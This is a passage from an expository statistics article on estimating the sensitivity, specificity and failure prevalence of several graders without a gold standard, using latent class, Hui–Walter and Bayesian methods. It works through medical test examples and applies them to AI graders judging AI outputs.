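r = T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / v.

Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4v, this is r = 1/v − 4, and so

v = 1 / (r + 4).

The prevalence is then θ = ½ − √(¼ − v) if T is positive and ½ + √(¼ − v) if T is negative, provided that the graders are better than chance. (The formula in Pepe and Janes's working paper has a plus sign under the root where there should be a minus.)

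Pepe and Janes found it intriguing that the prevalence depends only on this comparison of three-way with two-way association, and said they had no intuitive explanation. One explanation is that r is the squared skewness of the true status. Skewness measures how lopsided the split between failures and sound items is, and for a variable with only two values it depends only on the prevalence. If failures are rare, a small group of items gets flags from every grader while most items get none, and T is positive. At a prevalence of 50 percent, T is zero.

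In the running example, the eight patterns have these long-run frequencies:

| A | B | C | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | flag | 5.0625% |
| flag | flag | pass | 2.5875% |
| flag | pass | flag | 0.7625% |
| pass | flag | flag | 1.6875% |
| flag | pass | pass | 4.0875% |
| pass | flag | pass | 8.6625% |
| pass | pass | flag | 3.9875% |
| pass | pass | pass | 73.1625% |

The calculation uses nothing else:

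1. Adding the first two rows shows that A and B both flag 0.0765 of the items. Subtracting the product of their flag rates gives their covariance, 0.0765 − 0.125 × 0.18 = 0.0540. The same steps give 0.0439 for A and C, and 0.0468 for B and C.
2. Writing p with several subscripts for the share of items that all those graders flag, the third moment is T = p_ABC − p_AB × p_C − p_AC × p_B − p_BC × p_A + 2 × p_A × p_B × p_C = 0.02808.
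3. The ratio r is 0.02808² / (0.0540 × 0.0439 × 0.0468) = 7.11, so v = 1 / 11.11 = 0.09. Since T is positive, θ = 0.5 − √0.16 = 0.10.
4. A's Youden index is √[c_AB × c_AC / (v × c_BC)] = 0.75. Dividing A's covariances with B and C by v × 0.75 gives 0.80 for B and 0.65 for C.
5. A failure raises a grader's average verdict above its flag rate by (1 − θ)J, and a sound item lowers it by θJ. Hence Se = p + (1 − θ)J and 1 − Sp = p − θJ.

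The last step recovers the sensitivities and false alarm rates that the example started with. For A, these are 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.80 and 0.125 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.05. For B, they are 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.90 and 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. For C, they are 0.115 + 0.585 = 0.70 and 0.115 − 0.065 = 0.05.

With more than three graders, every pair and every triple gives an equation of the same form. Jaffe and colleagues combine these equations by least squares, which reduces the influence of sampling error in any one covariance. They also consider the case where the prevalence is known, as it may be for a well-studied disease. The covariances and flag rates are then enough to estimate the graders' accuracy without the third moment.

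### Two mirror-image answers

Step 4 took the positive square root. Taking the negative root for all three graders and a prevalence of 90 percent gives another solution that fits the eight frequencies just as well. In this solution, A has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.20. A's flag rate is still 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 12.5 percent. The two solutions divide the items in the same way but exchange the names of the classes, which statisticians call label swapping. In general, θ becomes 1 − θ, each sensitivity becomes 1 − Sp, and each specificity becomes 1 − Se.

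More data cannot show which solution is right, because both have the same likelihood. Walter and Franco (2008), in *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation*, found such "mirror images" when they estimated how accurately three laboratories had identified a genetic variant. They consider the choice straightforward in practice, since a sensitivity of 90 percent is far more plausible than a false-positive rate of 90 percent. Pepe and Janes choose by assuming that each test flags diseased people at least as often as healthy people, which means J is not negative.

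The signs of the covariances show which graders tend to agree and which tend to contradict one another. If only C were worse than chance, its covariances with A and B would be negative. A weaker assumption is therefore enough, either that one particular grader is better than chance or, as Jaffe and colleagues assume, that more than half of the graders are.

The assumption that graders do better than chance is almost certainly true of a competent radiologist. It is less safe for AI graders if the wrong answers are chosen to be deceptive. Suppose a test set pairs persuasive false answers with clumsy true ones, and every grader prefers the persuasive ones. The model would then label the false answers true and the true answers false, and estimate that the graders are accurate.

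### More classes and more graders

In 1977, Joseph Kruskal published a theorem that covers three graders and any number of classes. It gives conditions under which a three-way table of verdicts has only one decomposition into classes within which the three verdicts are independent. Rhodes, who gives a shorter proof, explains that the theorem grew out of a latent class model.

Each grader's confusion matrix has one row for each class. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number such that any set of that many rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If the three graders' ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, where K is the number of classes, the frequencies of the verdict combinations determine the class shares and all the error rates, apart from the names of the classes.

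With two classes, the ranks of the graders' matrices must total at least 6. A binary grader's matrix has two rows, and its rank is 2 if the rows differ and 1 if they are the same, which happens exactly when J = 0. Three informative graders therefore reach exactly 6, and replacing one with an uninformative grader lowers the total to 5.

Allman and colleagues extended the result to larger panels by treating groups of graders as one. Five binary graders, for example, can form two pairs and a single grader. Each pair has four possible joint verdicts, so it can distinguish up to four classes. The ranks can then reach 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, the total that Kruskal's condition requires for four classes. In general, 2⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 binary graders are enough for K classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That makes three graders for two classes, five for three or four classes, and seven for five to eight. Goodman's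 counterexample has four graders and three classes, which is one grader fewer than this rule specifies.

Graders with more possible verdicts can distinguish more classes. Three graders suffice under the same rule if each has as many possible verdicts as there are classes. Dawid and Skene had five anaesthetists and four categories, so they had more than enough graders.

These rules guarantee generic identifiability, which allows exceptions, such as a grader with J = 0 or a class with no items. Allman and colleagues show that the exceptions have measure zero, so drawing error rates at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one. They conclude that an analyst is unlikely to meet identifiability problems in practice. Their conclusion applies to models in which the graders err independently within each class. For more complex models, according to *Bayesian Latent Class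 Models in Malaria Diagnosis*, analysts generally cannot tell in advance whether the data will determine the answer.

### Weak graders and rare failures

Real data can also come close to an exception. The error rates are then identifiable in principle, but no realistic sample estimates them well. This is because each covariance has v and two J's as factors, and the third moment has v and three J's. If any of these factors is small, the evaluator has to measure a very small number and then divide by it.

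Suppose that three graders each flag 30 percent of failures and 10 percent of sound items, and that the prevalence is 10 percent. Every J is then 0.20, and each covariance is 0.0036. With 1,000 items, the standard error of a covariance is also about 0.0036. The third moment is 0.0006, with a standard error of 0.0014, so its estimated sign is close to a guess. That sign determines whether the estimated prevalence is below or above 50 percent. The third moment would be twice its standard error only with about 25,000 items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* similarly concludes that, for repeated verdicts from one AI grader, a positive J is enough for identifiability, but how well the model recovers the true status depends on the size of J.

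One weak grader also harms the estimates for the other two. If C is nearly uninformative, its covariances with A and B are both close to zero, and the formula for A's Youden index divides one by the other.

Low prevalence has the same effect even when the graders are good. At a prevalence of 1 percent, 1,000 items contain about ten failures. Even if the evaluator knew which ten they were, one more or one fewer detection would change A's estimated sensitivity by 10 percentage points. The uncertainty is much greater if the evaluator has only the verdicts. The table gives the standard error of A's estimated sensitivity when the true sensitivity is 0.80. The last column is calculated by propagating the sampling error in the eight frequencies through the formulas above.

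| Prevalence | Items | Failures | Standard error, true status known | Standard error, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 13 points | 35 points |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 4 points | 11 points |

With a standard error of 35 points, the data provide almost no information about A's sensitivity, and the approximation used to calculate the error is unreliable at that size. The last row has as many failures as the first, yet its standard error is nearly twice as large when the evaluator has only the verdicts. This is because information about A's misses comes mainly from items that B and C flag and A passes. Three-quarters of those items are failures at a prevalence of 10 percent, but only about a fifth are at 1 percent, and the rest are false alarms that B and C happened to share. Reducing the standard error to 4 points would require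 grading about 77,000 items.

Jaffe and colleagues prove that the error of their estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. They note that, for the balance between the classes, even an evaluator who knew every item's true status could not improve on this rate. But errors that shrink at the same rate can differ in size. In the last row of the table, both errors fall at the same rate, but one is almost three times the other.

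Walter and Irwig's chest X-ray data show a similar loss of precision. The formulas above reproduce the model's prevalence estimate, which implies that about 92 of the asbestos workers had pleural thickening. With 92 known cases, the standard errors of the readers' sensitivities would have been 4 to 5 percentage points, instead of the model's 11 to 17. The readers' false-positive rates have standard errors of at most half a point, because nearly all the men were healthy. An evaluator searching for rare failures can therefore learn a good deal about false alarms from verdicts alone, but very little about how many failures the graders miss.

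### Why a perfect fit is no evidence

The three-grader model is saturated, meaning it has as many free parameters as the data have free frequencies, seven of each. It can normally reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, whether or not the graders err independently. When it does, the usual test of fit, which compares predicted with observed frequencies, cannot detect dependence between the graders' errors.

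Pepe and Janes give an example with three hearing tests and 666 observations. The latent class model reproduces the frequencies of all eight patterns of test results and estimates the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54 percent. It estimates the first test's sensitivity at 0.84 and its specificity at 0.87. A gold standard was available in this case, and it put the prevalence at 42 percent and the first test's sensitivity and specificity at 0.66 and 0.60. The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and this agreement inflated the model's estimates of their accuracy.

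They conclude that three tests cannot show whether conditional independence holds, and advise strongly against using latent class analysis in practice with only three. The first claim has a narrow exception, because the assumption must be wrong if the formulas return an impossible value, such as a negative false alarm rate or the square root of a negative number, and the sample is too large for chance to explain it. But the estimates for the hearing tests were wrong even though they were all possible values.

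*Latent class modeling to compare testing platforms for detection of antibodies*, a study of blood tests for past chlamydia infection, likewise advises caution about estimates from saturated models, which have no spare degrees of freedom. The software used in the study gave no confidence intervals for these estimates. Walter and Irwig's standard errors show that their sampling uncertainty can be calculated. But such calculations rely on the model being right, so they would not have revealed the problem with the hearing tests.

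Outside information can make a test possible. If the evaluator knows the prevalence, only six unknowns remain for the seven frequencies, and the third moment becomes a prediction to compare with the data. A fourth grader leaves six spare frequencies, which Walter and Irwig suggest using for a test of fit. Part of that test is easy to do by hand. If four graders A, B, C and D err independently, then

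c_AB × c_CD = c_AC × c_BD = c_AD × c_BC,

because each product equals v² times all four Youden indices. If C and D are versions of the same AI model and share mistakes that the others do not, c_CD will be too large and the first product will exceed the other two. The check can miss mistakes that all four graders share, though. If some items are misleading in a way that raises every covariance by the same proportion, the three products remain equal.

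If an evaluator dropped the independence assumption altogether, adding graders would not help. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* describes the resulting model as a mixture of two classes with no restriction on the pattern of verdicts in either. With three graders, each class has seven free pattern frequencies. Adding the prevalence makes 15 unknowns, but the data still supply only seven frequencies. With four graders, there are 31 unknowns and 15 frequencies. Each new grader widens the gap, because the number of unknowns is always one more than twice the number of frequencies.

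## Two graders and two populations: the Hui–Walter method

Two graders on one population give three free frequencies, which are too few to estimate five unknowns. Hui and Walter get the additional frequencies by having the same graders examine a second population with a different failure rate. This helps when a third independent grader is hard to find.

### Six frequencies and six unknowns

The second population has its own table of verdicts, which adds three free frequencies. If each grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, the only new unknown is the second population's prevalence. There are then six frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

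With R graders and S populations, there are (2^R − 1)S free frequencies and 2R + S unknowns. Hui and Walter showed that there are enough frequencies whenever S is at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1). Two graders therefore need two populations, and three graders need only one. With a single grader there are never enough, because each new population adds one frequency and one unknown.

This gain depends on each grader's error rates being the same in every population. If they differ, each population has its own 2R + 1 unknowns. With two graders, that is again five unknowns and only three independent frequencies per population.

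Johnson, Gastwirth and Pearson (2001) explain in *Screening without a "gold standard"* that a Bayesian analysis of two tests in one population can still produce estimates by relying on its priors, but the standard errors may not shrink as the sample grows. With a second population, the estimates become more accurate as investigators test more people.

### Solving for the error rates

The formula for a grader's flag rate, p = (1 − Sp) + θJ, holds in both populations. Only θ differs between them, so from the first population to the second, the flag rate rises by

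Δ = dJ, where d = θ₂ − θ₁.

The false alarm rate has dropped out. In each population, the two graders' covariance is c = θ(1 − θ)J_A J_B if they err independently. Dividing it by the product of the two rises removes the Youden indices:

u₁ = c₁ / (Δ_A Δ_B) = θ₁(1 − θ₁) / d²,

u₂ = c₂ / (Δ_A Δ_B) = θ₂(1 − θ₂) / d².

These two equations contain only the two prevalences. Writing m = 1 + u₂ − u₁, the solution is

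d = 1 / √(m² + 4u₁), θ₁ = (1 − md) / 2, θ₂ = θ₁ + d.

Each grader's J is then Δ / d. The grader's false alarm rate is p₁ − θ₁J, and its sensitivity is that rate plus J. Hui and Walter's published formulas are equivalent to this solution. The negative root gives the mirror-image answer, which they exclude by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

### The tuberculin tests

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. In both, a hardened swelling above a fixed size after 48 hours counts as positive. One population came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

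| Mantoux | Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 14 | 887 |
| positive | negative | 4 | 31 |
| negative | positive | 9 | 37 |
| negative | negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | | 555 | 1,322 |

The calculation has five steps, shown here with rounded values:

1. The Mantoux test is positive for 18 of 555 people in the district (0.0324) and 918 of 1,322 in the sanatorium (0.6944), a rise of 0.6620. The Tine test's rate rises from 0.0414 to 0.6989, or by 0.6575.
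2. Both tests are positive for 0.0252 of the people in the district and 0.6710 in the sanatorium. Subtracting the products of the flag rates leaves covariances of 0.0239 and 0.1856.
3. The product of the two rises is 0.4352, so u₁ = 0.0549, u₂ = 0.4264 and m = 1.3716.
4. The difference in prevalence is d = 1 / √(1.8812 + 0.2195) = 0.6900. The prevalences are therefore (1 − 0.9463) / 2 = 0.0268 and 0.0268 + 0.6900 = 0.7168.
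5. Dividing the rises by d gives Youden indices of 0.9594 for Mantoux and 0.9530 for Tine. The false positive rate of Mantoux is 0.0324 − 0.0268 × 0.9594 = 0.0067, and the same step gives 0.0159 for Tine. The false negative rate is what remains after subtracting J and the false positive rate from 1.

These are the published estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Mantoux | 0.0067 | 0.0038 |
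| False positive rate, Tine | 0.0159 | 0.0056 |
| False negative rate, Mantoux | 0.0339 | 0.0069 |
| False negative rate, Tine | 0.0312 | 0.0062 |
| Prevalence, school district | 0.0268 | 0.0071 |
| Prevalence, sanatorium | 0.7168 | 0.0128 |

Hui and Walter checked the model's false negative rates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by growing the bacteria in culture. Among these patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.04 percent and the Tine test 3.31 percent, with standard errors of about 0.9 percentage points. The model's estimates were 3.39 and 3.12 percent, and Hui and Walter called the agreement satisfactory. The model reverses the order of the two tests, but the differences are well within sampling error.

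The check covers only sensitivity, and the culture-proven patients come from the same study as the sanatorium data, so it doesn't show whether the tests detect infection equally well in the school district. The verdicts contain little information about that either, because the model's estimates imply about 950 infected people in the sanatorium and only 15 in the district. The estimated sensitivities therefore almost entirely reflect the sanatorium patients.

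Hui and Walter also tried a much simpler method, proposed earlier by Greenberg and Jekel, and it worked nearly as well here. It treats the Mantoux test as perfect but estimates each error rate of the Tine test in the population where the Mantoux test's own errors matter least. In the district, 9 of the 537 people with a negative Mantoux result had a positive Tine result, a false positive rate of 1.68 percent. In the sanatorium, 31 of the 918 with a positive Mantoux result had a negative Tine result, a false negative rate of 3.38 percent. The full model's estimates are 1.59 and 3.12 percent. The simpler method requires one population with hardly any disease and another with a great deal, whereas the Hui–Walter method requires only that the prevalences differ.

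### When the prevalences are close

If the two prevalences are equal, both rises are zero and the formulas have no solution, because the evaluator effectively has two samples from the same population. If the prevalences are nearly equal, a solution exists but is very imprecise, because the formulas divide by small differences between flag rates.

Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005) studied this effect by simulation in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*. For the invented graders A and B, we can calculate it by propagating the sampling error through the formulas above. In the table below, the graders examine 1,000 items from each population, the first population has a prevalence of 10 percent, and A's true sensitivity is 0.80.

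| Prevalence in second population | Standard error of A's sensitivity, verdicts only | Standard error, true status known |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 12 points | 2.3 points |
| 40% | 4 points | 1.8 points |

Halving the difference in prevalence roughly doubles the standard error. Even with prevalences of 10 and 20 percent, the estimate is about half as precise as the one with a standard error of 6 points, which came from three independent graders and a single set of 1,000 items.

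These standard errors treat the items as a small sample from a much larger population. Johnson, Su and Gardner (2004) point out that this is wrong when investigators test every member of a child-care centre, village or herd, and develop methods for such finite populations. The same problem arises when an evaluator grades every reply in a fixed batch to find out how many failed.

### When accuracy differs between the populations

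The assumption of equal accuracy does not hold if failures are harder to see in one population than in the other. Toft and colleagues simulated a test whose sensitivity differs between populations. They found that the estimated sensitivity may be biased toward the test's sensitivity in the higher-prevalence population, which supplies most of the diseased subjects.

The bias can also affect estimates of quantities that did not change. Suppose an AI model fails on 10 percent of ordinary prompts and 40 percent of adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke bad behaviour. The adversarial failures are subtler, and a grader's sensitivity to them is 0.20 lower. The table shows the estimates the Hui–Walter method would give with unlimited data, first if only grader A's sensitivity falls and then if both graders' sensitivities fall.

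| Quantity | True value | Estimate if A's sensitivity falls | Estimate if both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, ordinary prompts | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Prevalence, adversarial prompts | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Sensitivity of A | 0.80, falling to 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.90, or falling to 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Specificity of A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

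If only A changes, its estimated sensitivity is close to its value on adversarial prompts, as Toft and colleagues' result would suggest, but slightly below it. B's specificity is overestimated even though B has not changed. If both graders change, the estimated failure rate on ordinary prompts is more than twice the true rate, and both graders' estimated sensitivities are below their true values in both populations. A test of fit would not reveal these errors because this model is also saturated.

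A third population makes it possible to check the model, because there are then nine frequencies and only seven unknowns. Under the model, all the populations lie on one straight line when B's flag rate is plotted against A's, and the estimates from any two populations predict the covariance in the third. In the case where both sensitivities fall, suppose the third population consists of ordinary prompts on a riskier topic, with a prevalence of 25 percent and the graders' usual accuracy. Its flag rates would be within half a point of the line, too close to suggest a problem, but its covariance would be 11.3 percentage points instead of the predicted 7.8.

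Veterinary researchers often use the method, and they defend the assumption of equal accuracy across populations in several ways. *Test characteristics of the tuberculin skin test and post-mortem examination*, a study of slaughtered cattle in Northern Ireland, treated ten administrative areas as ten populations, then refitted the model to subsets, such as younger and older animals, to see whether the estimated accuracy changed. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests* compared pastoralist and other herds in Tanzania. It argued for equal accuracy on the grounds that the animals were largely of the same breeds and the laboratories used common protocols and reagents.

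The way investigators create a difference in prevalence can undermine the assumption that each test is equally accurate in both populations. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis* divided cattle and buffaloes by the result of an earlier blood test, which is an effective way to separate high from low prevalence. But if the blood test mainly detects heavier infections, the tests under study may also be more sensitive in the animals it flagged.

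### When the errors are not independent

Shared mistakes inflate the estimates here, as they do with three graders. Suppose A and B have their usual accuracy and examine populations with prevalences of 10 and 40 percent. If their errors were independent, they would agree in flagging 72 percent of failures and 0.5 percent of sound items. If they instead agree in flagging 76 percent of failures and 2.5 percent of sound items, the method would estimate sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.95 instead of 0.80 and 0.90, and specificities of 0.97 and 0.93 instead of 0.95 and 0.90.

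Hui and Walter's own example is open to this objection, because Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests that depend on the same kind of reaction. A patient whose skin reacts weakly could test negative on both. If the tests had often missed the same patients, the model would have counted many of those patients as healthy, and its false negative rates should have been clearly lower than the rates among culture-proven patients. The model's rates were not clearly lower, which provides some reassurance, although sampling error could hide a modest difference.

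Adding populations does not remove the need to assume conditional independence. Toft and colleagues found that a model without this assumption is not identifiable, and that adding tests or populations cannot fix this. The problem remains even when there are as many frequencies as unknowns. With two graders, allowing for dependence adds two unknowns, one for failures and one for sound items, so three populations would supply nine frequencies for nine unknowns.

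Adding more populations does not remove the need to assume conditional independence. Each population's table of verdicts is a weighted average of two fixed tables, one for failures and one for sound items, with the prevalence as the weight. The populations' tables therefore all lie on a line segment whose unknown endpoints are the two fixed tables. Conditional independence determines the endpoints because the line has at most two points at which the graders' verdicts are independent. Without that assumption, endpoints closer together or further apart could also fit the data, and a new population would only add another point between them.

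### Choosing two populations of AI outputs

An evaluator can easily find two sets of AI outputs with different failure rates, such as responses to ordinary and adversarial prompts, easy and hard tasks, or outputs from a weak and a strong model. It is much harder to ensure that each grader is equally accurate on both sets, because whatever makes failures more common may also change how easy they are to spot.

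Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this for weak and strong models. Three AI graders judged code written by 35 AI coding agents for 250 real software issues, and the reference verdict was whether the code passed the software's tests. The graders' sensitivity depended heavily on which agent had written the code. GPT-6 Sol passed 2 percent of one agent's failures and 69 percent of another's, so its sensitivity ranged from 0.98 to 0.31. The other two graders had wider ranges.

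Some of this variation arises because some agents had few failures and because agents failed different issues. But on the same issues, the graders passed the stronger half of agents' failures 21 to 26 percentage points more often than the weaker half's. Using a weak and a strong agent as the two populations would therefore systematically violate the equal-accuracy assumption.

Dividing the items by task difficulty has a similar problem. In Li's coding data, hard issues produced more failures, and graders missed a larger share of them. Graders were 38 to 48 percentage points more likely to pass a failure on an issue that no other agent had solved than on one that all the others had. The relationship was reversed in a second data set, of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, so an evaluator cannot assume which way the bias will go. There, graders passed about 12 percent of failures on tasks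 that no other agent had solved, and 23 to 26 percent on tasks that at least one other agent had.

Specificity can change too. The website data come from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,302 runs by four agents that experts labelled as successful or not. Ameur and colleagues report how often three AI graders recognised the successful runs at different run lengths. These rates are specificities if failure is the positive class, though Ameur and colleagues call them sensitivities because they treat success as the positive class.

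| AI grader | Shortest third of runs | Longest third of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier analysis that they did not rerun, and they do not claim that length itself causes the drop. Lù and colleagues' overall rates are 0.72 for AER, 0.80 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini, depending on what the grader was shown. These rates are consistent with the breakdown if most of the successful runs were short.

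A drop of this size would make short and long runs a poor choice of populations. Suppose that GPT-4o catches 90 percent of failures and GPT-4o-mini catches 85 percent, whatever the task length, and that they err independently. Suppose also that an agent fails half of its short tasks and 90 percent of its long ones. Given the specificities in the table, the Hui–Walter method would estimate the failure rate at 53 percent on short tasks and 98.6 percent on long ones. The evaluator would conclude that the agent succeeds at 1.4 percent of long tasks when it actually succeeds at 10 percent.

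If failures on ordinary and adversarial prompts differ in how hard they are to see, an evaluator could split each kind of prompt into two groups with different failure rates and estimate the graders' accuracy separately for each kind. Each split must change how often failures occur without changing how hard they are to see. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* recommends this kind of design for a tuberculosis test in vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. Assuming the test is equally accurate in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals would reduce the required sample from about 80,000 to 40,000. If that assumption were false, the gain in precision would be spurious, and the single estimate would be biased in opposite directions for the two groups of cattle.

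Nobody appears to have published an application of the Hui–Walter method to AI graders. The closest work, *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024), applies it to ordinary machine-learning classifiers and compares the estimates with known labels. In one experiment, two classifiers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, with women and men as the two populations. Slote and Lee trained the classifiers on different columns of the data to make their errors independent.

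| Quantity | Hui–Walter estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, logistic regression | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| False positive rate, random forest | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| False negative rate, logistic regression | 39% | 55% |
| False negative rate, random forest | 21% | 48% |

The method overestimated both classifiers' accuracy on every measure, and none of the 95 percent intervals for the error rates contained the true value. Correlated mistakes would produce this pattern. For example, a classifier that uses education and one that uses occupation may both label a poorly paid lawyer a high earner. The classifiers may also have been more accurate for one sex than for the other.

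In a second experiment, on breast tumours, the intervals did contain all four true error rates, but the estimated prevalences were 82 and 3.5 percent when the true ones were 64 and 12 percent. Slote and Lee consider the results promising for order-of-magnitude estimates. Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues were more cautious in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach* (2005). They compared the method with standard approaches and suggested that it may be more useful for assessing agreement than diagnostic performance.

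## Bayesian estimation and what the priors contribute

An evaluator with two graders and one population has only three free frequencies from which to estimate five unknowns. Bayesian estimation supplies the missing information from outside the verdicts. The evaluator expresses what is already known about each unknown as a probability distribution, called the prior. Bayes' rule combines the priors with the verdicts to give an updated distribution, called the posterior.

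Earlier methods for two tests made up for the shortfall by fixing some of the unknowns, for example by treating both specificities as known. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, objected that investigators almost never know these values exactly, and replaced the fixed values with distributions that cover a plausible range.

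### Beta priors

The usual prior for a sensitivity, specificity or prevalence is a beta(α, β) distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Its density at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1), and its mean is α / (α + β). The beta(1, 1) prior is flat, meaning that every value is equally likely.

Beta priors are easy to update. If a grader's sensitivity has a beta(α, β) prior and the grader then flags s failures and misses t, the posterior is beta(α + s, β + t). The prior therefore has the same weight as α + β earlier failures, α of which the grader flagged.

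Joseph and colleagues applied the method to 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Each had two tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. A stool examination is positive only if someone sees the parasite under a microscope, so it misses many infections. Serology, a blood test for antibodies, tends to overstate prevalence because it can react to other infections or stay positive after a cure. The stool examination was positive for 24.7 percent of the refugees and serology for 77.2 percent.

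A panel of experts at the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases helped set a 95 percent range for each test's sensitivity and specificity, based on published studies and clinical opinion. Joseph and colleagues converted each range into a beta prior with a mean at the middle of the range and a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range's width. They gave the prevalence a flat prior because they knew very little about it.

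| Quantity | Range | Prior | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, stool examination | 5–45% | beta(4.44, 13.31) | 18 |
| Specificity, stool examination | 90–100% | beta(71.25, 3.75) | 75 |
| Sensitivity, serology | 65–95% | beta(21.96, 5.49) | 27 |
| Specificity, serology | 35–100% | beta(4.1, 1.76) | 6 |

### The Gibbs sampler

The posterior has no convenient formula, because nobody knows how many people in each cell of the table of results were infected. The Gibbs sampler gets around this by drawing random values for the hidden counts:

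1. Choose starting values for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities.
2. For each cell, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a person with those results is infected. Draw the number of infected people in the cell from a binomial distribution with that probability.
3. Treat these numbers as known, and draw a new prevalence, sensitivity and specificity from the updated beta distributions.
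4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, discard the early rounds, and keep the rest as a sample from the posterior.

The table shows step 2 for the refugees, starting from a prevalence of 0.76, sensitivities of 0.31 for stool examination and 0.89 for serology, and specificities of 0.96 and 0.67.

| Stool examination | Serology | People | Probability of infection | Expected number infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
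| positive | positive | 38 | 0.99 | 37 |
| negative | positive | 87 | 0.86 | 75 |
| positive | negative | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| negative | negative | 35 | 0.27 | 10 |

If the draw matched the last column, 124 people would be infected, and the stool examination would have detected 39 of them and missed 85. The sampler would then draw a new prevalence from beta(1 + 124, 1 + 38) and a new stool sensitivity from beta(4.44 + 39, 13.31 + 85), which has a mean of 0.31.

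Like the EM algorithm, the sampler alternates between hidden statuses and error rates, but it uses random draws where EM uses averages. The spread of the draws therefore measures the uncertainty in each estimate. Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 rounds, discarded the first 500, and repeated the analysis from several starting points to check that the results agreed. Ausvet's online calculator for animal diseases uses the same method.

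### What the two tests showed

The results below are medians with 95 percent credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the model and the priors are right.

| Quantity | Prior | Stool examination alone | Serology alone | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.50 (0.03–0.98) | 0.74 (0.41–0.98) | 0.80 (0.23–0.99) | 0.76 (0.52–0.91) |
| Sensitivity, stool examination | 0.24 (0.07–0.47) | 0.30 (0.21–0.47) | – | 0.31 (0.22–0.44) |
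| Specificity, stool examination | 0.95 (0.89–0.99) | 0.95 (0.88–0.99) | – | 0.96 (0.91–0.99) |
| Sensitivity, serology | 0.81 (0.63–0.92) | – | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.89 (0.80–0.95) |
| Specificity, serology | 0.72 (0.31–0.96) | – | 0.58 (0.22–0.94) | 0.67 (0.36–0.95) |

Using both tests narrows the interval for the prevalence considerably, but much of the precision comes from the priors. Even if the four cell counts were exact long-run frequencies and the tests erred independently, every prevalence from 20 to 81 percent would fit the counts. A prevalence of 50 percent would require the stool examination to detect at least 44 percent of infections. This is consistent with the data but at the very top of the prior range for the stool examination. That prior is therefore the main reason the interval starts at 52 percent.

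The estimated specificity of serology hardly moved from its prior. Joseph and colleagues attribute this partly to there being only about 39 uninfected people. But the prior is equivalent to data on only six people, so 39 people known to be uninfected would easily have outweighed it. If the hidden counts were known to be those in the earlier table, the interval would be about 0.52 to 0.79. The actual interval is much wider because it is uncertain how many of the 87 people who tested positive only on serology were infected.

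Fixing the error rates would have hidden this uncertainty. With serology alone, assuming a sensitivity of exactly 80 percent and a specificity of exactly 70 percent gives an interval for the prevalence of 78 to 99 percent. Using the priors for these two rates instead widens the interval to 23 to 99 percent.

### Why more data do not settle the answer

In an identifiable model, the verdicts eventually outweigh any prior that does not rule out the truth, but in a nonidentifiable model some of the prior's influence is permanent. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, explains this by dividing the unknowns into two parts. The first part completely determines the frequencies of the verdicts, so unlimited data reveal it exactly. The second part has no further effect on those frequencies, so once the first is known, the posterior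 for the second is its prior conditional on the first, and more data cannot change it.

For two graders with independent errors, the first part is the three free frequencies, and the second can be the two false alarm rates, f_A and f_B. Combining the formulas for a grader's flag rate, p, and the graders' covariance, c, gives the odds of failure:

θ / (1 − θ) = (p_A − f_A)(p_B − f_B) / c.

The evaluator can calculate p_A, p_B and c from the verdicts but must get the false alarm rates from another source. For the invented graders A and B, the true rates of 0.05 and 0.10 give prevalence odds of 0.075 × 0.08 / 0.054 = 0.111, or a prevalence of 10 percent.

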